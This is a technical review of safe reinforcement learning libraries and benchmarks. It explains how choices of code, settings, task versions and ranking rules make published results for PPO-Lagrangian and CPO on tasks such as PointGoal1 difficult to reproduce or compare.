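# Safe reinforcement learning libraries and the reproducibility of published results

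## Constrained reinforcement learning and the choices behind a reported score

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost, a number that marks harmful behaviour, which the agent must keep under a limit while earning reward. A warehouse robot might earn reward for each delivery and incur cost for each collision. Researchers develop these methods mostly in simulation and compare them on shared benchmark tasks, often with code from a public library such as OpenAI's safety-starter-agents (2019) or the later OmniSafe, SafePO and FSRL.

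Such a comparison assumes that the names of an algorithm and a task are enough to identify a result, but published results for PPO-Lagrangian, the field's most common baseline, differ substantially on the widely used task PointGoal1. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported an average reward of 12.46 per episode and an average cost of 37.62, about 50% over the cost limit of 25. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) used the same limit and reported almost twice the reward, 22.83, with a cost of 25.52, about half a unit over the limit.

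Other papers add to the spread. On an older version of the task, *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) reports a reward of 16.17 at a cost of 21.82, and *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021) reports a reward of 19.00. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) reports a cost as high as 90.27, though it studies agents with incomplete information and may have altered what the robot observes. A reader cannot tell from the scores alone whether the differences come from the algorithm, the program, the task or the way of counting.

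### The constrained problem

At each time step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and collects a reward r_t. It chooses using its policy, π, which here is a neural network that turns an observation into probabilities over actions. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards in an episode.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the standard formal version of the safe problem. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Besides the reward, the environment produces a cost c_t at every step, and someone chooses a cost limit d. The task is then to

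maximise J_R(π) = E[Σ r_t]  subject to  J_C(π) = E[Σ c_t] ≤ d

where E is the average over the episodes that the policy produces. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy whose episodes alternate between a cost of 0 and a cost of 50 satisfies a limit of 25. Stricter versions exist, such as a bound on the worst episodes or a separate bound for every state, but the benchmark results here use the average. Many papers also write the two sums with a discount factor that shrinks later terms, while the scores they print are plain totals per episode.

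In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the OpenAI researchers Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued against simply subtracting a penalty from the reward, because nobody can convert a desired level of safety into the right penalty before running the algorithm. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and too large a one can leave the agent learning nothing. With a limit, researchers can specify the safety requirement directly, but the algorithm then has to find the penalty itself.

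### Advantages, TRPO and PPO

Most of the methods in this field learn by making actions more likely when they turned out better than expected. The advantage measures "better than expected". A second network, the critic, predicts the future reward V(s) from a state s, and the simplest estimate of the advantage compares that prediction with what followed:

Â_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Here γ is a discount factor, usually 0.99. If the critic predicts 10 from both the current state and the next, and the action earns 1, the advantage is 1 + 0.99 × 10 − 10 = 0.9. Generalised advantage estimation, which both Ji's and Spoor's groups used, combines such comparisons over many steps, balancing noise in the rewards against errors in the critic.

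The agent gathers a batch of experience with its current policy π_k and then improves the policy on that batch. The batch is poor evidence about a policy that behaves very differently, so the update has to stay small. Let ρ_t be the probability that the new policy gives to the action taken, divided by the probability under π_k. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) places an explicit bound on the change:

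maximise E[ρ_t Â_t]  subject to  D(π_k, π) ≤ δ

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart, and δ is the permitted distance. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) gets a similar effect with cheaper arithmetic, by cutting off the benefit of large changes:

maximise E[min(ρ_t Â_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t)]

The clip function holds ρ_t between the two bounds. With ε = 0.2, the objective does not increase further when a good action becomes more than 20% more likely than before, or a bad one more than 20% less likely. Clipping removes the incentive for larger changes but does not prevent them, so many programs also stop an update early once the divergence passes a target, a rule that does not appear in the formula.

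### The Lagrange multiplier

Lagrangian methods fold the constraint into the objective with a weight λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of  J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

If a policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and a large enough λ makes the whole expression arbitrarily bad. If the policy stays under the limit, the worst λ is zero, and only the reward counts. The best policy under this objective is therefore the one with the highest reward among those that respect the limit. Spoor and colleagues write the two operations in the opposite order, and cite a 2019 proof by Paternain and colleagues that the order does not change the optimum in constrained problems of this kind. The proof applies to exact solutions, so the order may still matter for a neural network after a finite amount of training.

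In practice the program alternates. It improves the policy for a while with λ fixed, measures the average cost, and then adjusts the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

The learning rate η sets the size of the adjustment. If λ = 1, η = 0.035, the measured cost is 45 and the limit is 25, λ rises by 0.035 × 20 = 0.7, to 1.7. Ji and colleagues used the same η but passed the adjustment through Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step, so the first step would be about 0.035 whatever the size of the violation.

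λ also has a memory. It grows for as long as the cost stays above the limit and is still high when the cost comes back down, so the agent tends to become too cautious, after which λ falls and the cost climbs again. The documentation page OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* lists overshoot among the known problems, along with the need for different settings on different tasks. A large starting value or learning rate for λ risks a low reward, and a small one risks violations.

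PPO-Lagrangian combines these parts. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) describes a typical implementation for two simple balancing tasks. The implementation adds a cost critic alongside PPO's reward critic, computes separate advantages for reward and cost, and updates the policy using a combination of the two weighted by the multiplier λ. It adjusts λ using the average cost of newly finished episodes.

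### PointGoal1

In PointGoal1, a robot named Point moves on a flat surface using two controls, one for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. It has to reach a goal, a circle on the ground. When it gets there, a new goal appears elsewhere and the rest of the layout stays the same. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, the area contains eight hazards and one vase that the robot may hit without penalty. Hazards are also circles, and the robot can physically drive through them. The layout is random in every episode, so the agent cannot memorise a route.

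The robot has motion sensors and three rings of simulated lidar, one each for the goal, the hazards and the vase, with sixteen readings per ring. It never receives a map, and Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* page stresses that all of these observations are local.

At each step, the reward is how much closer the robot has moved to the goal, negative if it has moved away, plus a bonus if it arrives. In *engine.py*, the core file of OpenAI's original Safety Gym, the bonus and the reward per unit of distance are both 1 by default. A robot that moves 1.5 units closer and reaches the goal therefore earns 2.5. If every trip is that length, the return of 22.83 in Spoor's study amounts to about nine goals per episode, and the return of 12.46 in Ji's study to about five.

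In Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues' benchmark, an episode lasts 1,000 steps. Each step inside a hazard has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0, so a limit of 25 allows the robot to spend up to 2.5% of its time in hazards. The experimenter chooses the limit, and nothing about the task singles out 25.

### From a name to a number

Between the words "PPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1" and a printed score lie at least eight layers of choice.

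- The base learner. "PPO" covers a family of programs. Ray and colleagues' version relied on early stopping in place of the other stabilising devices that PPO programs often contain.
- Cost estimation. A program may discount future costs or count them in full, and it needs some rule for episodes that the time limit cuts off. Spoor and colleagues discounted cost at 0.99 per step, while the recipe in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* applies no discount.
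- The multiplier rule. Besides the basic update there are controllers that also react to the current violation and to its rate of change. Spoor and colleagues kept the basic update but rescaled the cost gradient, so that reward and cost pull equally hard on the policy when λ is 1.
- Hyperparameters, the settings that a person fixes before training. Some, such as PPO's clip range, belong to any PPO program, and others, such as the starting value of λ, exist only because of the constraint. Ray and colleagues tuned theirs by hand and cautioned against reading the results as the best that each algorithm can do.
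- Seeds. The seed fixes the random choices in a training run, from the initial network weights to the layouts. Over ten seeds the return in Spoor's study varied by ±1.85, and in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, also over ten, by ±5.89.
- The task version. Ji and colleagues rebuilt Safety Gym on newer physics software and adjusted the Point robot to stop it oscillating. Costs can change too. Safety-Gymnasium's *Geom* page gives a hazard cost that grows with depth inside the circle, whereas the original code has a switch, on by default, that turns every cost into 0 or 1. A program with the graded formula and no such switch would report different costs for identical driving.
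- The cost limit. *SHAPO* (2026) sets it at 10 on PointGoal1 and *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) at 40. When Spoor and colleagues lowered it from 25 to 10, the return of their PPO-Lagrangian fell from 22.83 to 6.62.
- The ranking rule, including how the experimenter takes the measurement. Spoor and colleagues averaged over the last 5% of training. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, tests the finished policy over 128 episodes.

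The same data can produce different winners under different ranking rules. Ray and colleagues ranked every agent that exceeds the cost limit below every agent that stays within it. Under that rule, the winner on PointGoal1 in Ji's results is TRPO-Lagrangian, with a return of 18.99 at a cost of 22.87. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a 2017 method that solves for a constraint-respecting update at each step, had a higher return of 20.52, but at a cost of 27.44. A reader who tolerates a 10% excess as noise would put CPO first. Applied strictly, the rule also counts Spoor's PPO-Lagrangian as breaking the limit, which it exceeded by 0.52.

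The layers also interact. λ sets the weight of cost relative to reward, so if a new version of the task gives half as much reward for the same behaviour, λ must also be halved to keep the same balance. The same starting value of λ can therefore suit one version of the task and be badly off in another, even when the algorithm is unchanged.

This makes the two scores at the start hard to reconcile. Both groups used the same task suite, limit, clip range, divergence target and nominal learning rate for λ. But Ji and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units and started λ at 0.001, while Spoor and colleagues used 512 units per layer and started λ at 1. They also used different libraries, and only Spoor's group reported the gradient rescaling. Any of these differences could account for part of the ten-point gap, and separating their effects takes experiments that change one thing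 at a time.

### Three senses of reproducibility

"Reproducible" can mean three things here, and a result may pass one test and fail another.

The narrowest form of reproduction is rerunning the same code with the same settings. Using the original seeds checks that the published number came from the published program. Using fresh seeds also checks that the number was not due to luck. Spoor and colleagues released their code and report that a single run takes about 23 core-hours, so repeating one ten-seed result takes about 230 core-hours. A rerun cannot expose a mistake in the program because it repeats the mistake.

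Reimplementation means writing a method's code again, either from its description or with an older program as a guide. It tests whether the description contains everything that matters. Ji and colleagues did this for SafePO, checking their code line by line against established programs, and then compared the results with those of OpenAI's library. Even so, their PPO-Lagrangian violated the constraint on PointGoal1, reaching 47% of unconstrained PPO's return at 1.5 times the cost limit, while OpenAI's version met it, reaching 66% at 0.77 times the limit.

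In the broadest sense, reproducing a result means reaching the same conclusion under other conditions, such as different tasks, limits or base learners. The scores can differ as long as the claim holds, for instance that one method keeps to its limit more reliably than another. This sense matters most to anyone choosing an algorithm, and it is the hardest to settle. Contrary to the 2017 paper that introduced CPO, Ray and colleagues found that Lagrangian methods kept to the limit more reliably than CPO did. They inferred that their tasks were harder than the earlier ones. If so, both results can be correct, and the original conclusion applies more narrowly than it seemed to.

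## Reference benchmarks: OpenAI's 2019 baselines and the changing verdict on CPO

The 2019 finding against CPO came from a reference benchmark, a study in which one team runs several methods in one codebase on the same tasks. This fixes most of the choices that vary between papers, including the task version, the cost limit and how results are measured. The remaining differences in score come from the methods themselves, how well the team implemented and tuned each one, and the seeds. A reference benchmark can therefore show that one method beat another in that code with those settings, but not that it would do so again in someone else's code.

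Joshua Achiam, one of the benchmark's three authors, was also the first author of *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), which introduced CPO. The result went against his own method, so the team is unlikely to have been biased against CPO or to have misunderstood it.

### Design of the 2019 benchmark

Ray and colleagues made 18 constrained tasks by combining three robots, three jobs and two levels of difficulty. The robots are Point; Car, which steers by driving two wheels independently; and Doggo, which has four legs and twelve joint controls. The jobs are reaching a goal, pressing the highlighted button among several, and pushing a box to a goal. Level 2 has more obstacles than level 1. Depending on the task, the robot incurs cost for entering hazards, touching fragile vases or fixed pillars, pressing the wrong button, or hitting moving objects called gremlins.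 Any step in which one of these happens has a cost of 1, even if several happen at once.

The team ran five algorithms. PPO and TRPO received no information about cost and showed how an agent behaves without a constraint. PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO had to keep the average cost per episode under 25. The Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps per run and Doggo for 100 million. Each pairing of algorithm and task used three seeds, for a total of 270 runs and 10.8 billion steps. The team recommended SG6, a subset of six tasks, for groups with less computing power.

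The authors warn that their hand-tuned settings may not show each method at its best. With more tuning, the Lagrangian methods might have earned more reward, and CPO might have met the limit.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* announcement of 21 November 2019 described the Lagrangian methods as surprisingly better than CPO and released the code as safety-starter-agents. According to SourcePulse's summary, *safety-starter-agents*, the repository contains scripts for rerunning the paper's experiments and is designed more for simple comparison between the algorithms than for the best performance of any one. OpenAI has since archived the repository and plans no updates.

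### Three metrics and a strict ranking rule

Returns and costs differ greatly between tasks, so the authors divided each score by the score of unconstrained PPO on the same task:

normalised return = J_R / J_R(PPO)

normalised violation = max(0, J_C − d) / (J_C(PPO) − d)

normalised cost rate = ρ / ρ(PPO)

The first two metrics use values from the end of training. If PPO finishes with a cost of 65 and another agent with 35, PPO exceeds the limit of 25 by 40 and the other agent exceeds it by 10, so the other agent's violation is 10/40, or 0.25. A small minimum value for the denominator prevents division by zero. The cost rate ρ is the sum of all costs over the whole of training divided by the number of steps. With episodes of 1,000 steps, a limit of 25 corresponds to ρ = 0.025. "Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" concedes that ρ cannot distinguish a steady run from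 one that swings between very high and very low cost.

These are the averages over all 18 tasks:

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO earned more than twice the return of either Lagrangian method. Its constraint violation was about half that of TRPO, the method it extends, so it did respond to the constraint. It still ranks below the Lagrangian methods because, under the benchmark's ranking rule, no amount of return makes up for exceeding the limit.

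A softer rule, such as subtracting w times the violation from the return, could reverse the order. CPO would then score 0.784 − 0.593w and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.331 − 0.018w, so CPO ranks higher for any w below about 0.79. The strict rule is still the natural one for a constrained problem, because a policy that exceeds the limit doesn't solve the problem.

Even the strict rule needs some leeway, because the Lagrangian methods' violations are small but not zero. The authors accepted values "within noise of zero". An exact zero is hard to reach under the formula because a run that finishes under the limit counts as 0 and cannot offset a run that finishes over it. A method whose runs scatter evenly around the limit of 25 would still show a positive violation.

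The averages also hide that some agents met the limit while achieving almost nothing. On the six tasks with the Doggo robot, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian stayed safe, but their normalised returns were only 0.0 and 0.054. CPO's return was 0.552, but its violation was 1.065, higher than unconstrained PPO's.

The ranking of the two Lagrangian methods depends on the choice of tasks. One feasible method dominates another if it is better on either return or cost rate and at least as good on the other measure. Over all 18 tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian has a higher return but also a higher cost rate, so neither method dominates. On SG6, TRPO-Lagrangian dominates, with a return of 0.565 against 0.38 and a cost rate of 0.322 against 0.323, though the difference in cost rate is only 0.001.

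### How CPO computes an update

A Lagrangian method adjusts its multiplier gradually over many updates. At every update, CPO instead searches for the small policy change that would raise the reward most while keeping the cost within the limit.

The difficulty is that nobody knows the cost of a policy that has not yet run. Achiam and colleagues therefore estimate it from the batch that the current policy π_k has just collected:

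maximise E[A_R]  subject to  J_C(π_k) + E[A_C] / (1 − γ) ≤ d  and  D(π_k, π) ≤ δ

A_R and A_C are the advantages for reward and cost. The averages use actions from the candidate policy π but states visited by π_k. The last condition is TRPO's bound on how far the policy may move.

A neural network has thousands of parameters, which makes even this problem hard to solve exactly. CPO replaces it with a simpler one. Let x be the change in the parameters, g the direction in which reward rises fastest, b the same for cost, and c = J_C(π_k) − d the current excess over the limit. The matrix H describes how quickly the policy's behaviour changes with its parameters. The simpler problem is

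maximise g·x  subject to  c + b·x ≤ 0  and  ½ x·Hx ≤ δ

and, when some step can satisfy both conditions, its solution has the form

x = s H⁻¹(g − λb)

The number s sets the length of the step, and λ (ν in the 2017 paper) again weights cost against reward. CPO calculates λ from scratch at each update, so there is no starting value or learning rate to tune for it.

A policy with two parameters shows the possible cases. Let H be the identity matrix, the maximum step length be 1, g = (1, 1) and b = (1, 0), so that increasing either parameter raises reward but only the first raises cost.

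- If the policy sits exactly on the limit, c = 0 and the first parameter must not increase. The best step is (0, 1), with λ = 1.
- If it exceeds the limit by 0.5, the first parameter has to fall by 0.5. The best step is about (−0.5, 0.87), with λ ≈ 1.58.
- If it exceeds the limit by 1.5, no permitted step is long enough to repair the damage. CPO then ignores reward and takes a recovery step, (−1, 0), which reduces cost as fast as possible.

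After choosing a direction, the program tries the full step and shortens it until the estimated constraints hold. Implementations of this check vary. The code excerpt in OmniSafe's *Constrained Policy Optimization* rejects a step if it raises the estimated cost by more than the amount left under the limit. When the policy is already over the limit, the code accepts any step that does not raise the estimated cost, even if the policy stays over the limit. It also lets the divergence reach 1.5 times its target.

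The 2017 version of CPO also had a failure predictor, a small network that estimated the probability that the agent would enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps (5 or 20, depending on the task). CPO added that probability to the cost, a technique called cost shaping. An agent heading for a hazard therefore incurred cost before reaching it, which gave the constraint a safety margin.

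### Where the errors enter

Errors enter at several points in this procedure. The first is the use of old states. A new policy takes the agent to new places, where its cost may be higher than the batch suggests. Achiam and colleagues proved that even an exact solution of the first problem guarantees only

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the size of the new policy's average cost advantage in the state where it is largest. With the 2017 settings, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, the added term is about 5,600 × ε. An ε of only 0.01 would allow an excess of 56, in experiments whose limits were 10 or less. The proof therefore says little about how closely CPO will keep to a limit in practice.

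The next error comes from replacing curved functions with straight lines, and the divergence with a parabola. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that no analysis bounds the gap between the original problem and this approximation. The matrix H is also too large to invert, so the program approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b with an iterative method.

Sampling noise also affects c, g and b. The 2019 runs used batches of 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, for Point and Car. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 30, the batch average has a standard error of about 5.5, more than a fifth of the limit. The 2017 batches were larger and most episodes were much shorter, so Ant-Circle had about 200 episodes per batch and Point-Gather had more than 3,000. A Lagrangian method smooths this noise because λ accumulates over many updates, whereas in CPO each noisy estimate directly affects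 the next policy update.

The cost advantages depend on a setting of generalised advantage estimation that controls how many future steps each estimate combines. Achiam and colleagues found that a value of 1 made CPO overestimate the cost gradient on the more complex robots and take unsafe steps. They searched over 0.5, 0.92 and 1, chose 0.5 for those robots, and reported that 0.92 worked nearly as well. This detail appears in the appendix, so someone who reimplemented CPO from the main text alone could easily miss it.

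### The successive verdicts

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks. In Circle, the agent earned reward for running around a large circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe zone. In Gather, it collected apples and avoided bombs. The agents were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid, and the paper tested five of the six pairings of agent and task. CPO brought the cost close to the limit and held it there, while a Lagrangian method with the same trust-region step overshot and undershot the limit. On Ant-Circle, the Lagrangian method seemed safe until the agent learned to run, around iteration 350, and then the cost spiked.

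In that comparison, the plotted cost included the failure predictor's addition in every environment except Point-Gather, so the true cost was lower than the curves show. The Lagrangian method usually reached the limit by the end, but it was criticized for exceeding it during training.

The 2019 violation score measures only the end of training, so the two studies roughly agree about where Lagrangian methods finish. They disagree more sharply about CPO, which met its limit in 2017 but exceeded it in 2019. CPO also did worse than TRPO-Lagrangian on Ray and colleagues' cost rate, which covers the whole of training, at 0.646 against 0.265.

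Later papers mostly repeated the negative verdict. In *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021), CPO sometimes failed to learn a safe policy on harder Safety Gym tasks, such as those with the Car robot, and its recovery step failed to reduce the cost. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) reports that CPO had the highest reward on PointGoal and PointCircle but violated the constraint in all four tasks in the comparison. It attributes the violations to approximation errors and cites the 2019 benchmark for this explanation, so it adds little independent evidence about the cause.

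*Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* also attributes CPO's violations to its approximations, which it describes as likely to be worse in large and complex systems. But TRPO-Lagrangian, which never solves CPO's linearised constraint, also broke the limit badly on the paper's Ant task. Something else about the task or the trust-region code may have caused the violations.

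The FSRL library's README gives a different account of CPO. It says that the Safety Gym implementation fails to satisfy constraints, that many papers using such code may have inherited the failure, and that CPO can achieve good safety performance "in most tasks" with FSRL's code and suitable hyperparameters. The README gives no table of results for this claim and no experiment that varies the code and the hyperparameters separately. The task libraries it mentions, Bullet-Safety-Gym and Safety-Gymnasium, also differ from the original Safety Gym, so "most tasks" may include easier ones.

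The fullest later figures are in OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, which gives results for 14 tasks after 10 million steps with a limit of 25. Six are velocity tasks, in which a simulated animal or humanoid has to move without exceeding a speed limit. The other eight are navigation tasks of the Safety Gym kind, with the Point and Car robots. Counting the tasks on which each method's average cost is within the limit gives:

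| Method | Velocity tasks | Navigation tasks | Mean navigation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6 of 6 | 0 of 8 | 40.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 32.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 5 of 6 | 2 of 8 | 28.7 |

A single library reproduces both the 2017 paper's favorable verdict on CPO and the 2019 benchmark's unfavorable one. CPO has the best record of the three on the velocity tasks but fails on every navigation task, with average costs from 28.84 on PointGoal1 to 48.92 on PointButton2.

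But CPO's failure on the navigation tasks is milder than in 2019. Applying Ray and colleagues' violation formula to OmniSafe's average costs gives about 0.16 for CPO, 0.05 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.03 for TRPO-Lagrangian. In 2019, CPO's violation was 0.353 on the Point tasks and 0.361 on the Car tasks. The comparison is rough because the 2019 figures also include the Push tasks, and Ray and colleagues applied the formula to each run before averaging. Still, the three methods rank in the same order as in 2019, and CPO is much closer to the other two.

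### Testing the explanations

Ray and colleagues' own explanation is that their tasks were harder. The best support for it is the difference between OmniSafe's results on velocity and navigation tasks, since the library and the limit stay the same while the tasks change. This support is incomplete because OmniSafe supplies settings for each algorithm and environment, and these may also differ between the two groups of tasks. CPO's failure on PointCircle in *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* is evidence against the explanation if that task resembles the 2017 Circle task, where CPO tracked its limit almost exactly.

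Safety Gym could be "harder" in more than one way. Its layouts change, which clearly distinguishes it from the 2017 Circle tasks, where the safe zone was fixed, but less clearly from Gather, where apples and bombs spawned at the start of each episode. For Point and Car, each batch also held fewer episodes than in any of the 2017 tasks. Running CPO on PointGoal1 with batches several times larger would be an easy way to test the effect of the number of episodes. If its cost then fell to the limit, the problem would lie more in noisy estimates than in the task itself.

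The second possible explanation is that Ray and colleagues left out the failure predictor used for cost shaping. Achiam and colleagues ran CPO with and without cost shaping on the 2017 tasks. Cost shaping removed almost all of the remaining error, but CPO nearly satisfied the constraint even without it. The omission is therefore unlikely to explain a violation as large as 0.593, unless the predictor matters far more in Safety Gym, which the benchmark did not test.

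OmniSafe's documentation describes cost shaping but lists no setting for a failure predictor, and FSRL's CPO agent has no argument for one either. If OmniSafe's runs didn't use one, CPO can meet a cost limit on six velocity tasks without a predictor. A safety margin may still help when the constraint binds, because CPO then aims for a cost exactly equal to the limit, and random errors will often push the cost over it.

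*Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) offers more direct evidence about that boundary. It introduces C-TRPO, which replaces CPO's trust region with one that takes the constraint into account and adds a recovery rule that moves the policy further from the limit. C-TRPO kept to the constraint better than CPO on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and ablations, which remove one part at a time, indicated that both changes reduced violations. The paper attributes the gain over CPO to slower and less frequent oscillations around the limit. This identifies a weakness in CPO's design that even a bug-free implementation would have, but it doesn't show how much that weakness contributed to the 2019 failure.

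The effects of tuning and code are the hardest to separate. The 2017 paper shows that one setting of the cost advantages could make CPO unsafe, and OpenAI's researchers expected in 2019 that better tuning would improve their methods. FSRL's developers credit its settings and implementation together. Its default divergence target is 0.01, as in the 2017 experiments, but its networks are smaller than the 2019 ones and its default cost limit is 10 instead of 25. A clean test would run the safety-starter-agents and FSRL versions on the same original Safety Gym task, first with identical settings and then with each version using the other's settings.

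The tuning of the Lagrangian method also matters. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues tried two learning rates for its multiplier, 0.001 and 0.01, and reported the better one. They normally started the multiplier at zero. Starting it at 1,000 on the Point tasks kept the agent within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward. Part of the reversal may therefore come from improved Lagrangian methods between 2017 and 2019, on top of any decline in CPO.

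The *OmniSafe* paper (2023) reports that the library's developers used Safety Gym and velocity tasks to check their algorithms against the original papers' results. The original CPO paper used neither set of tasks, so the check could not compare CPO scores on the same tasks.

CPO remains a common baseline, and the same unresolved choices affect recent comparisons. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) ran a hyperparameter search for its Lagrangian baseline but not for CPO, which it left at the default divergence bound of 0.01. *CSPO* (2026) compares its method with CPO in OmniSafe on five locomotion and four navigation tasks. OmniSafe's own tables show opposite results for CPO on those two kinds of task, so its overall standing in such a comparison depends partly on how many of each the experimenters include.

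## Reference benchmarks: OmniSafe, SafePO, FSRL and other later libraries

OpenAI's 2019 code became hard to use within a few years. It depends on version 1 of the machine-learning framework TensorFlow, which is obsolete, and the *OmniSafe* paper gives this as a main reason for writing a successor. The Safety Gym tasks also became outdated, because they used the physics simulator MuJoCo through a package called mujoco-py. Ji and colleagues report that support for mujoco-py ended after 2021.

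Several groups therefore wrote replacement libraries. They wrote new code for the algorithms but kept their names, and some also kept the tasks and the limit of 25. Comparing their published tables gives a rough test of how much a score depends on the library.

### Five libraries

*Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) is the earliest of the five. Gronauer wanted tasks that did not depend on MuJoCo, which was then proprietary, so the tasks run on the free simulator PyBullet. The algorithms are in a separate codebase, RL-Safety-Algorithms. SafePO and OmniSafe come from the same group at Peking University. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) extends Safety Gym with more robots, including arms and a drone, and with hazards that chase the robot.

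| Library | Developers | Methods | Tasks | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Safety-Algorithms | Sven Gronauer, Technical University of Munich | 5 | 16, in Bullet-Safety-Gym | Algorithms separate from tasks |
| SafePO | Peking University | 16 | 54, in Safety-Gymnasium | One file per algorithm |
| OmniSafe | Peking University | 32 | Safety-Gymnasium | Shared classes that algorithms inherit |
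| FSRL | Zuxin Liu and Zijian Guo | 7 | Bullet-Safety-Gym and Safety-Gymnasium | Extension of Tianshou, a general library |
| GUARD | Carnegie Mellon University | 8 | 72 test suites | Self-contained algorithms, all based on TRPO |

The counts for RL-Safety-Algorithms and GUARD include unconstrained TRPO. OmniSafe's count of 32 algorithms comes from the registry in its README, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. It includes off-policy, model-based and offline methods.

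Libraries can use the same name for different algorithms. FSRL's PPOLagrangian, for example, is PPO with a PID multiplier, which extends the basic update rule. FSRL's evaluation script can also load the best model saved during training instead of the final one, which could raise a score without any change to the algorithm.

The libraries differ in how thoroughly their developers test them. OmniSafe's *Features*, a comparison by its own developers, reports test coverage, the share of a program's lines that automatic tests execute. It gives 97% for OmniSafe, 91% for SafePO and no figure for RL-Safety-Algorithms or safety-starter-agents. Changes to OmniSafe also need approval from at least two reviewers. Automatic tests catch crashes well but can easily miss an agent that learns badly, because a program with a wrong loss term still runs.

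OmniSafe's maintenance is harder to judge. Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) chose OmniSafe for *SafeOR-Gym*, a benchmark of industrial planning problems, partly because it was actively developed. But Ecosyste.ms' *PKU-Alignment/omnisafe issues and pull requests*, an undated snapshot, suggests less activity. Its 22 newest entries are 21 issues, mostly questions from users, and one documentation change. The latest proposed change to the code was about ten months old.

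The Safety-Gymnasium repository of Ji and colleagues provides the tasks for both Peking University libraries. According to an undated index entry, the repository was last updated more than a year earlier, but the index had not refreshed that entry for nine months. It is unclear whether anyone still maintains FSRL, GUARD or RL-Safety-Algorithms in 2026.

### Adapters and wrappers

OmniSafe separates the learning algorithm from the code that connects it to the simulator. An environment wrapper handles tasks such as restarting finished episodes and normalising observations. An adapter then prepares the data for the learner, and an action wrapper converts the learner's output into commands the robot accepts. A researcher can change one of these parts without changing the others.

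Replacing the adapter can change the problem itself. The *OmniSafe* paper's example is Sauté RL, a 2022 method that gives the agent a running account of its remaining cost budget. Without discounting, the account z follows

z_0 = 1,  z_{t+1} = z_t − c_t / d

With a limit of 25, ten steps in a hazard reduce z, the fraction of the budget remaining, from 1 to 0.6. The agent's observation includes z. The agent earns the normal reward while z is positive and a fixed, low reward once the budget has run out. This makes the problem unconstrained, so plain PPO can tackle it without a Lagrange multiplier.

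But the new problem is stricter, because a CMDP limits the average cost, whereas Sauté RL is designed to keep every episode within the budget. In OmniSafe's results for PointGoal1, the Sauté version of PPO has a return of 7.06 and a cost of 20.04, while PPO-Lagrangian has a return of 12.96 and a cost of 25.80. Some of the difference in return may come from the stricter requirement rather than from how well each algorithm learns.

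Another formulation ends an episode as soon as its cost reaches the limit. On five of the eight navigation tasks in OmniSafe's table, PPO with this rule has a cost of exactly 25.00 ± 0.00, so every evaluated episode must have reached the limit and stopped. Under a strict ranking rule, these results count as feasible, even though the agent never learned to finish an episode safely.

### OmniSafe's consistency claim

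The *OmniSafe* paper reports no scores from its check against the original papers in Safety Gym and velocity tasks, and it does not define how close two scores must be to count as consistent.

OmniSafe's benchmark page does compare some results with outside code, but only for unconstrained methods. It sets OmniSafe's versions against those of Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3, two general reinforcement learning libraries, on six velocity tasks. OmniSafe's PPO has the highest return on four of the six, but the scores are far apart:

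| PPO return | OmniSafe | Tianshou | Stable-Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,296 | 2,607 | 1,781 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,507 | 6,299 | 5,075 |
| Swimmer | 113 | 38 | 274 |

This comparison shows that OmniSafe's PPO is competitive, but not that it reproduces a known result. The length of training is also unclear. On Humanoid, OmniSafe's PPO has a return of 1,106 in this comparison and 9,116 in the main table, where training lasted 10 million steps. Shorter training probably explains the lower figure, since the page also describes runs of 1 million steps.

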